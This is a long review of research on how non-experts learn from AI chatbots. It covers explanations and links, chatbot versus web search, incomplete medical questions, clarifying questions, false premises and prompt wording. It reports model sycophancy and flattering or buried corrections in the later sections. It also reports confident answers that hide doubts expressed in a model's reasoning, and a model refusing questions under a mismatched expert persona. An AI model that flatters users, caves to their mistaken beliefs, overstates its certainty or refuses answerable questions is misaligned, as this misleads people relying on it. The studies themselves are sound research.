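The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and readers' confidence followed the wording closely. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer, both gaps were narrower for all three models, so readers can evidently use a warning when they get one.

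The researchers simulated this by selecting matching cases afterwards, so no participant used a chatbot that adjusted its own wording. Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions also didn't improve. A physics novice who learns that answer A is doubtful still doesn't know whether B, C or D is right. The warning would be more useful in everyday use, because the reader could check other sources.

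Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why default explanations sound too sure. Preference training may favour convincing text, which fits the finding that reward models score correct answers lower when they begin with a doubt. Or a model that has given an answer may then write whatever fits it. Their procedure encouraged this, because they took the model's most likely answer and then asked the model to explain it. Something similar may happen when chatbots state the answer in the first sentence.

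### What explanations and sources do to belief

An explanation might help readers catch a wrong answer, or it might make that answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this on 308 US adults. For each of eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, participants read a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta and then gave their own answer. They didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links or both.

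| Share of Theta's answers that participants accepted | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Participants accepted wrong bare answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The relevant comparison is therefore along each row. Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When a wrong answer had both, the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

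These rates imply that adding an explanation to links would still help readers if the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, readers would end up with the right answer 77% of the time if they saw both, and 71% of the time if they saw only links. Readers would probably also come to trust a chatbot with a good record more than these participants trusted Theta.

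Explanations also reduced curiosity. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, about the same as for right answers with explanations. Asking a follow-up question is one of the few ways a novice who can't check the content can discover an error.

#### Answers that contradict themselves

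Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

The contradictions probably helped participants doubt the answers, but there were only three, and those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Most participants accepted the contradictory answers anyway, as many did in the logic exercises with altered conclusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. That would help most when readers don't know enough to notice a contradiction themselves, for example if an account of candy said in one paragraph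 that the sugar must be hot to glow and in another that the light is cold. It would not catch a false explanation that is consistent throughout.

Some readers also mistake a model's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. In the preliminary study, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, nine treated its explanations at least partly this way. One participant took a citation to mean that the information had come from that source. The experiments on post-rationalization show that the information can come from elsewhere even when the cited source supports the sentence.

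### Whether readers open the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, although each saw four responses that had links. Another 45 opened at least one link in each of the four. Participants opened a link in 26% of the responses that had any, compared with 64% in the preliminary study, where a researcher was watching. People may check more when observed, so the lower figure is probably closer to ordinary behaviour. However, paid participants have little reason to care about the answer to a question such as how many people live in Brazil, and someone reading about their own medicine might check more often.

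In another experiment, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that gave links. Only about one in four opened any of them, a similarly low rate, according to *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* in Science News Explores. Shiri Melumad, a marketing professor and one of the researchers, writes in an essay for ScienceAlert that participants who had read a summary weren't motivated to look at the original sources.

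People can also check an answer without using its links. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary browsing and found that people who took up chatbots visited a broader range of websites and increasingly combined chatbots with search engines. This is better evidence about everyday habits than an experiment with a fictional chatbot. But these people may not have been checking the chatbot's answers, since they could have visited other websites or opened a search engine to look up something else.

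When Theta was wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened a link got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

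Onweller and colleagues' tests showed that links in real answers are often worse than these. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Their own results give some support to this concern. When Theta was wrong, links still raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

#### Putting the evidence beside the claim

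If few readers open links, a chatbot could show them the evidence directly. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and testing how much of each source to preview. A chatbot could go further and show the supporting passage beside each claim. Next to the sentence about wintergreen, the reader would see the two lines of the article that describe how the flavouring turns ultraviolet light into blue light. If the passage never mentioned ultraviolet light, the reader could see the problem without opening the link.

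Quoting the supporting passage from a cited page would address the most common fault in current citations, which is that the page opens and is on topic but doesn't contain the fact. The software would have to copy the passage from the page, because a model quoting from memory can invent the quotation too. It would also have to choose passages that a novice can follow, and a two-line excerpt can easily omit that a study was done in mice. Readers also can't tell from a single passage, or from a link, whether other pages disagree. The experiment with Theta didn't include such passages, so it can't show how many more errors readers would catch with them.

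### Learning from a chatbot or from a search

A reader can believe a correct explanation and still learn little from it. The largest comparison of chatbots with web search is *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Melumad and Yun. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people who learned from a language model's summary reported shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search results. They also felt less invested in the advice they then wrote.

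*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. The second gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. A third, on how to lead a healthier life, compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, the summary above them. The people who read summaries spent less time both learning and writing, and their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person.

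The second experiment is the most informative because a difference in content can't explain its result. Melumad and Yun propose that people learn by finding and combining sources, which a summary does for them. Adding web links to the summaries didn't remove the effect, which is unsurprising if three-quarters of people ignored the links.

It is less clear whether the result applies to technical science. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025) reports that the topics included gardening, healthier living and financial scams. Most adults already know something about these, and many different pieces of advice would be reasonable. But there is mostly one right explanation of why candy sparks, so it would be a good sign if fifty readers gave similar accounts. A novice may also find it much harder to combine five articles about light from crystals than five about tomatoes.

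The experiments also measured depth mainly through what participants said they had learned and the advice they wrote. A separate group of 1,501 evaluators rated the advice based on chatbots lower, but people's willingness to follow advice doesn't show whether it is correct. Participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, so many may have made as little effort as the tool allowed.

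#### Two studies that found little difference

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected to find a similar disadvantage for chatbots but didn't. They had 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research. The chatbot users added an average of 2.8 new arguments and the search users 2.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' critical reasoning scores were also almost identical (2.8 and 2.9 out of 4), as were their ratings of how much they had learned.

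The study was large enough to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one. Nearly everybody has heard the arguments about school uniforms, so participants had little to learn from either tool. They were also unusually well educated, with 87% holding at least a bachelor's degree. The study is reasonable evidence that chatbots don't make people reason worse about familiar debates, but it is weak evidence about subjects that are new to the reader.

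The smallest of these experiments comes closest to the situation of a science novice. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, asked 20 university students, many of them studying finance or management, how the internet and the power grid work. Each student wrote an essay about one of these topics, spent up to ten minutes learning about it with ChatGPT or Google, and wrote the essay again. They then did the same with the other topic and the other tool. Two science teachers graded the essays without knowing which tool each student had used.

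Both tools improved the essays considerably, and the final essays didn't differ significantly overall. Accuracy was the only single measure that differed significantly, with the ChatGPT essays averaging 4.1 out of 5 and the Google essays 3.6. That is encouraging, since people usually worry that chatbots invent facts. But the researchers compared seven measures, and if the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one looking significant by luck. The students could also use their notes while writing, so the essays reflect both what they had understood and what they had written down.

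The students typed about ten words at a time to ChatGPT and five to Google. They referred back to an earlier answer or explained what they needed the information for only when using ChatGPT. Even so, they didn't learn more overall with ChatGPT than with Google. A student who asks for a simpler version has noticed a gap in their knowledge, which is useful, but the chatbot then fills it for them.

### Feeling that one understands

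People can think they understand something because they read a fluent explanation of it, as Cruz and Lombrozo's participants did when they rated jargon they couldn't reproduce. Chatbots make this mistake easy because readers can follow their explanations from start to finish without supplying anything themselves.

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested whether a different kind of chatbot could reduce the problem. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four chatbots built on the same model, Llama 4 Maverick. The standard version only answered questions. The second asked users to explain the material back in their own words and corrected them. The third raised counterarguments and likely misconceptions. The fourth gave hints and withheld the solution until the user had tried the problem.

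Participants used their chatbot to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about finding a coin with a balance scale. After each task they rated their own understanding, and a researcher graded what they wrote. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their grades were the lowest of the four groups, averaging 1.9 out of 3 for the concept and 1.4 out of 4 for the puzzle.

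Participants who had to explain the concept themselves rated their understanding a little lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36 out of 3. The researchers conclude that this group's confidence matched its knowledge best. This fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that writing one's own explanation makes empty explanations less appealing. One participant said that explaining something meant having to understand it first.

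The evidence from the concept task is weak, however, because the four groups' grades didn't differ significantly and a self-rating out of 5 can't be compared directly with a grade out of 3. The puzzle gave a clearer result. Users of the chatbot that gave hints did significantly better than users of the standard one, by 1.14 standard deviations, which is a large difference, and they didn't find the task more demanding.

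Even on the puzzle, where the combination of features worked better, the experiment can't separate the effect of hints from that of shorter answers or quizzes. The standard chatbot gave one long, complete answer, while the others kept to a paragraph or two and also offered summaries and quizzes. One user of the standard version complained of too many details.

Standard chatbots can also seem engaging without teaching much. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on tests than students who used traditional study methods. In the Chinese high school, analogies similarly raised students' confidence more reliably than their accuracy.

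### Where chatbots have helped

Studies of formal education are generally more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025, each combining the results of many studies, found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge among students who used language models. It describes these findings as provisional.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* covers only randomized trials. Twelve of them, with 955 participants, tested language models as personal learning aids. On average, these aids raised knowledge test scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 70th percentile. But results varied widely between trials. The reviewers estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88, and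 they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

Summaries can help too. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies that recorded where people looked, describes an experiment in which students watched a video. Those who also had a machine-written summary or a machine-made diagram of the main ideas did better on an immediate test than those who had neither. These results may look so different from Melumad and Yun's because the students had the summary in addition to the original material, while Melumad and Yun's participants had one instead of the websites.

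### Guidance, effort and the kind of test

A student on a course usually has a teacher, who can notice when they have misunderstood an answer and choose a question they are ready for. The chatbot that gave hints did a little of this by making users attempt the puzzle before it showed them a solution. A novice at home normally has neither a teacher nor hints, so they are closer to the people who used the standard chatbot. This may partly explain why studies of formal education are more favourable than the comparisons with web search, though the studies differ in many other ways. *The calculator analogy* makes a similar point about calculators, whose effect on learning seems to depend a good deal on teaching methods and context.

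Effort may explain much of the disagreement among the comparisons with web search:

| Study | Topics | Time spent with the chatbot, compared with search | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | gardening, health, scams | less | shorter, less original advice |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | familiar debates | more (8 minutes against 5½) | no significant difference |
| Divekar and colleagues | the internet, the power grid | no significant difference | no overall difference, somewhat higher accuracy |

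Chatbot users did worse in the studies where they spent less time, and about as well where they spent as long or longer. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?*, Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024) describe instant answers as trading depth of processing for efficiency, which would explain this pattern. With only three sets of studies, the pattern could be a coincidence, and time is a crude measure of effort. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen point out that their chatbot users may have needed more time just to read long responses.

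If effort is what matters, the loss may be acceptable. Someone who wants to know roughly why candy sparks may be happy with a two-minute explanation that they half remember a week later, though they may not realize how little they have retained. Melumad and Yun's participants reported learning less from summaries. But users of the standard chatbot in Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment thought they understood very well, and participants in *Search or Chat?* felt they had learned the same amount with either tool. People's impressions of their own learning are inconsistent across these studies, so a study that relies on them can't establish which tool teaches more.

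How researchers test learning also affects which tool looks better. For an essay written with notes, it helps to find the right facts, which a chatbot does quickly. Advice to a friend benefits from variety, which comes more easily from several websites. An exam taken alone measures what students can do without help. Divekar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bastani and colleagues in which students used ChatGPT as a crutch in mathematics, so their skills suffered when they lost access to it. Testing them with the chatbot still open would not have revealed this.

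The studies of school uniforms, power grids and coin puzzles all tested people within minutes of using the chatbot. A reader who can explain the sparks right after the chat, while the words "ultraviolet" and "flavouring" are fresh in mind, may forget how they connect by the next day. The reader can check by trying to write the explanation from memory the next day, without looking at the chat.

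## What novices leave out of their questions

In most of the studies so far, researchers wrote the questions, but novices have to write their own. If they leave out information the chatbot needs, it may give a poor answer even when it could have explained the topic well.

One way to measure this is to compare three scores on the same task: the model's score when it works alone from a full description, people's scores when they use the model, and people's scores when they use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. If people using the model do much worse than the model alone, information is getting lost in the exchange. If they also do no better than people using their usual methods, the model isn't helping them.

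In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 1,298 UK adults and ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

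| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | about 47% | about 43% |

The 47% is an estimate. People using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as people using a model, which gives 47% if a third of the model users' answers named one. The 43% is the average for all participants, since the groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

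The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much was lost when participants used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for every relevant condition may well name more, which would improve its chances. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because each answer had to be one of five options. On that measure, the models alone led by about 12 points or more.

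### Where the information got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. So about 26 of the 60 points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least 34 were lost afterward.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked. One user with the symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

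Some of the failures were the model's. In two conversations it began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others it focused on one unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

In one pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the first person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. This case is harder to classify because the second person left out an important detail and GPT-4o gave reassuring advice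 without asking about it.

The largest loss came when users did not adopt good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. A more complete question would not have fixed that, although it might have led the model to suggest fewer wrong conditions.

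The models in this study are now old, as Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, before models that reason before answering were widely used. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but the researchers doubt that the people using them would necessarily do better too.

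Simulated patients did not reproduce real people's results. When GPT-4o played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. GPT-4o had instructions to act as if it had no medical knowledge, but what it had learned about medicine may still have affected which symptoms it mentioned.

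### When novices with a model did much better

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for novices working on computer-based biology problems. Accuracy was over 17% for novices with access to several models from mid-2025 and about 5% for those with only the internet, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold difference. The paper describes the first group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

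Even so, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The clearest exception was a set of difficult exam questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants found some of those questions online, which may explain part of the difference.

A third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 novices in an eight-week laboratory trial. The share who completed the core set of tasks did not differ significantly between those with models (5.2%) and those with the internet alone (6.6%).

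These studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. The biology problems came as written questions, which participants could presumably give to a model word for word. Bean and colleagues' participants had to describe a situation themselves, one that the researchers had deliberately filled with irrelevant details. Some of the biology participants had up to 13 hours and could compare several models' answers, and 83% of those with models tried to verify what they were told. The models were also most of a year newer. In the laboratory, participants had to do the physical work themselves, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model.

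How much a model helps also depends on what people can find without it. A search for common symptoms quickly leads to a good National Health Service page, so a model can add little. There is no such page for difficult biology questions, and the novices who had only the internet got nearly all of them wrong.

Users with some training may get more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 medical students, students given a model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students were typically in their eighth semester, so they would have known many of the terms and been better able than novices to judge the model's suggestions. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on their training.

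### What a novice can't put into a question

Novices may not know which details matter, what the thing they are asking about is called, or that they have assumed something false. Suppose three people want to know about light from candy:

- "Why does candy glow?"
- "How hot does wintergreen candy have to get before it sparks?"
- "I crushed a wintergreen candy with pliers in a dark room and saw a blue flash when it broke. A sugar cube gave a much fainter flash. What makes the light, and why is the wintergreen candy brighter? I know what static electricity is but never studied chemistry."

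The first question could be about the sparks or about sweets that shine under an ultraviolet lamp. The model will probably explain only one, and a reader who has never heard of either may not notice if it is the wrong one.

The second question assumes that heat causes the light. A good answer would say that the candy doesn't have to get hot and explain the electric discharge, rather than give a temperature.

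The third question describes what the person saw, which rules out several explanations. The flash appeared at the moment of breaking, in a dark room, so it isn't a dye glowing under a lamp. The comparison with a sugar cube separates the sugar's effect from the flavouring's. The question also indicates where the explanation can start, all without using the word "triboluminescence".

However, the third question is hard for a novice to write. Anyone can report a blue flash, but a person would probably try the sugar cube only if they already suspected that the flavouring mattered. Writing a well-specified question often requires some of the knowledge the person is asking for. The participant who left out that the headache was sudden had that detail in the scenario but evidently didn't realize how important it was.

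Models give better answers to better-specified questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for questions in standard test sets that have no single interpretation without more context. Depending on the set, 16% to over 50% of the questions were underspecified in this way, and models did significantly worse on them. When the researchers rewrote these questions to be fully specified, keeping the expected answers the same, the models consistently improved. They describe this improvement as an upper bound, and novices would often fall short of it because they don't know what to add.

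### Whether the model asks

Doctors deal with incomplete descriptions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot could also ask questions before it answers, but until recently most models rarely did.

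*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One example was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When answering the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. They did so even less often when the prompt included passages from Wikipedia, so search may make a model less likely to check what the user meant.

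Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence that models recognize it is weaker than it looks. A model that called every question ambiguous would have been right about all 575 ambiguous ones, and several models called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous too.

Newer models ask more questions, at least about health, but they often give advice first. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients who began with short, vague messages. In eight of the 12 first replies, the model asked at least three questions relevant to the problem's urgency. But in nine of the 12, it gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. A patient who feels ill may follow the advice without reading the questions at the end.

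One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". All three models replied with advice suited to food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. Later messages revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can be an emergency. But when a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warning signs and asked questions.

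This suggests that the models became cautious when a message sounded alarming. A novice who doesn't recognize a serious problem is likely to write a message that doesn't sound alarming, and may get the least careful reply. The study tested only four patients, once each per model, so it can't establish how often this happens. Adding an instruction to ask questions first stopped the early advice in all 12 cases, but even then only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply.

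The choice of questions matters more than their number. *MedRoundsQA (2026)* compared models with resident physicians on 60 difficult cases. Both could question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The physicians correctly diagnosed 48% of the cases and the models 27%, although the physicians used 40% fewer turns. The model that asked the least stopped after five turns and was right 25% of the time.

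Whether a chatbot asks for clarification may also depend on the software around the model. *AM-Bench (2026)* tested agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions, and how often they asked for clarification varied more with the software that ran the model than with the model itself. Those were computer tasks, not explanations, but companies also decide how their chatbots should behave, so the same model may ask more questions in one product than in another.

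### Questions that contain a mistake

A question with a false premise looks complete, so it is less likely to prompt a clarifying question from the model. The model has to detect the false premise and correct it.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that support it. In December 2025, models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. With the most insistent wording, the range was 37% to 70%. The same models were only 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall with reasoning than without it.

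These rates are probably too high for an ordinary question. They are averages over five wordings, and in two of them the user asks for an article supporting the claim, which a novice who wants an explanation wouldn't do. Answers that take no side also count as failures. Most of the models were small or already a generation old.

The reasoning models also took sides too readily. When the evidence for a claim was mixed, the correct response was to stay neutral, but they did so only 4% to 18% of the time. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of these cases, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, but the answers tended to sound confident, so a novice who read only the answer would not learn of the doubt.

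Some recent models are much better at rejecting questions that make no sense. Arena, a website that compares models, reports that 88 model configurations clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of nonsense questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and Claude models took the top 11 places. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted such prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025.

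The choice of chatbot can therefore make a large difference, though these tests may not be a good measure of how chatbots handle a novice's false premises, which are usually reasonable. Most things that glow in a kitchen are hot, so a novice might ask how hot the candy gets. A model could miss that mistake even if it rejects obvious nonsense.

Even when a model corrects the user, the correction can be hard to find. *Pushback in a Haystack (2026)* describes models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective. For an experiment with readers, the researchers collected responses that praised or confirmed the user's statement at least twice before correcting it indirectly. Such a response to the second candy question might begin "Great question! You're right that crushing candy releases energy", and mention several sentences later that the light comes from an electric discharge. An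 expert would see that this contradicts the premise, but a novice might conclude that the heat causes the discharge.

### Agreeing with the user

Models also tend to be sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy (2026)* cites earlier work that defines sycophancy as aligning a response with what the user believes, or seems to believe, even when that is illogical or false. Preference training may encourage this, since people may prefer answers that agree with them.

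Models seem especially likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief when their initial answer is uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions (2026)* tested three models on questions based on real online searches, with and without a mistaken belief added by the user. All three sometimes changed to a wrong answer that matched the belief. With reasoning turned on, Alibaba's Qwen did this for 56% of its initially uncertain answers, and ByteDance's Doubao for 40%.

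If this holds more generally, a novice's guess will influence a model's answer most on subjects that little has been written about, where models are most often uncertain. Someone who asks about an obscure mineral and adds "I assume it's the friction?" may get an explanation based on friction, when the same model would have answered "I don't know" without the guess.

Mentioning someone else's belief can also affect the answer. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, in which some messages mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, this significantly changed the chatbot's recommendations, mostly towards less urgent care.

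Mistakes can also build up over a conversation. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* describes several 2026 studies in which a simulated user disagreed with the model's first answer. The models often accepted false suggestions and then made further errors based on them. A novice who questions a correct answer because it sounds odd may therefore lead the model to abandon it.

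## Which changes to the prompt help

A prompt can give the model information it lacked, such as a paper or a description of what the person saw. It can also specify the form of the answer, such as its level or whether it includes quotations. Adding a phrase such as "think step by step" or "you are a world-class physicist" mostly does little to make recent models more accurate, although much popular advice recommends it. Researchers have tested phrases like these many times.

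### Politeness, threats and thinking step by step

Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, published some of the most careful tests in four Prompting Science Reports in 2025. All four reports used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of the questions right.

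A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every question 100 times with each prompt. They used three thresholds for passing a question: at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 answers correct. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, because a model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would pass nearly all of them at 51 and almost none at 90.

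With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions at the lowest threshold and 30% at the highest. The report describes 30% as not significantly better than guessing among four options. That is too harsh, because someone who made a new guess each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row. The 25% benchmark fits only someone who guesses once and then repeats that guess.

The researchers also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o did about equally well with both overall, but one wording scored 61 percentage points higher on one question, and the other scored 63 points higher on another. These are the largest gaps among 198 questions, so they may be somewhat exaggerated, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce gaps that large over 100 attempts. The wording may therefore matter a lot to someone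 with a single question, who has no way of knowing which wording to use.

Other work on politeness is no more helpful. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) describes an earlier study in English, Chinese and Japanese, in which rude prompts generally lowered accuracy, extra politeness didn't reliably raise it, and the best level of politeness varied by language.

Specifying the answer's format had a more reliable effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed the formatting instruction from GPT-4o's prompt, the share of questions the model got right every time fell from about 30% to 22%. The share it got right most of the time hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made the model more consistent on questions it could already usually answer.

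In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five models with eight additions to the prompt, including the offer of a $1,000 tip and a threat to kick a puppy. None helped reliably, though scores on single questions changed by as much as 36 points. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised one model's score by almost 10 points on one of the two tests. An invented email about shutting the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of the question.

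"Think step by step" has a better record, but mostly with older models. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that it raised the average accuracy of five models without built-in reasoning, by 13.5 points at most. However, the comparison prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking. Few novices would type that, and many models already reason a little when given only the question, so the gain in ordinary use would be smaller. Of three models with built-in reasoning, two gained about 3 points in accuracy and one lost about 3, while answers took 20% to 80% longer.

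Newer models have replaced all those in the reports, and they can still be sensitive to wording. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on the unusual task of judging an author's age. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt described the text as coming from a community-college biology final. An instruction to consider the intended audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. Neither change had a detectable effect on the three weakest models, so a phrase that helps one model may not help another.

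### Telling the model who it is

A persona prompt tells the model who it is, such as "you are a physicist". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested such prompts in their guides. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested them on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used two hard tests, GPQA Diamond and a set of 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a named field. Others told it that it was a layperson, a young child, or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

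On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert persona. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained, for example, 8.9 points with an engineering expert persona. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not improve significantly, so the effect may be specific to one model.

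The low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy. All three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona did for GPT-4o. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models. In one odd result, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by almost 10 points.

Telling a model that it is an expert in the wrong field could be worse than not calling it an expert at all. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in an unrelated subject, it refused to answer in an average of about 10.6 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A novice may not know whether sparking candy belongs to physics or chemistry, so naming a field of expertise in the prompt carries a small risk.

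The study's baseline already included the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant", so it didn't compare expert personas with no persona at all. That probably matters little, since the first Wharton report found no noticeable change in average scores without this line. A more important limitation is that the questions were multiple choice, and a persona could improve an explanation without changing which option the model picks.

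#### "You are a child" and "explain this to a child"

The prompt "You are a child" tells the model to write as somebody who knows little, and a good imitation of a child includes a child's mistakes. "Explain this to a child" specifies the reader without asking the model to write as if it knew less.

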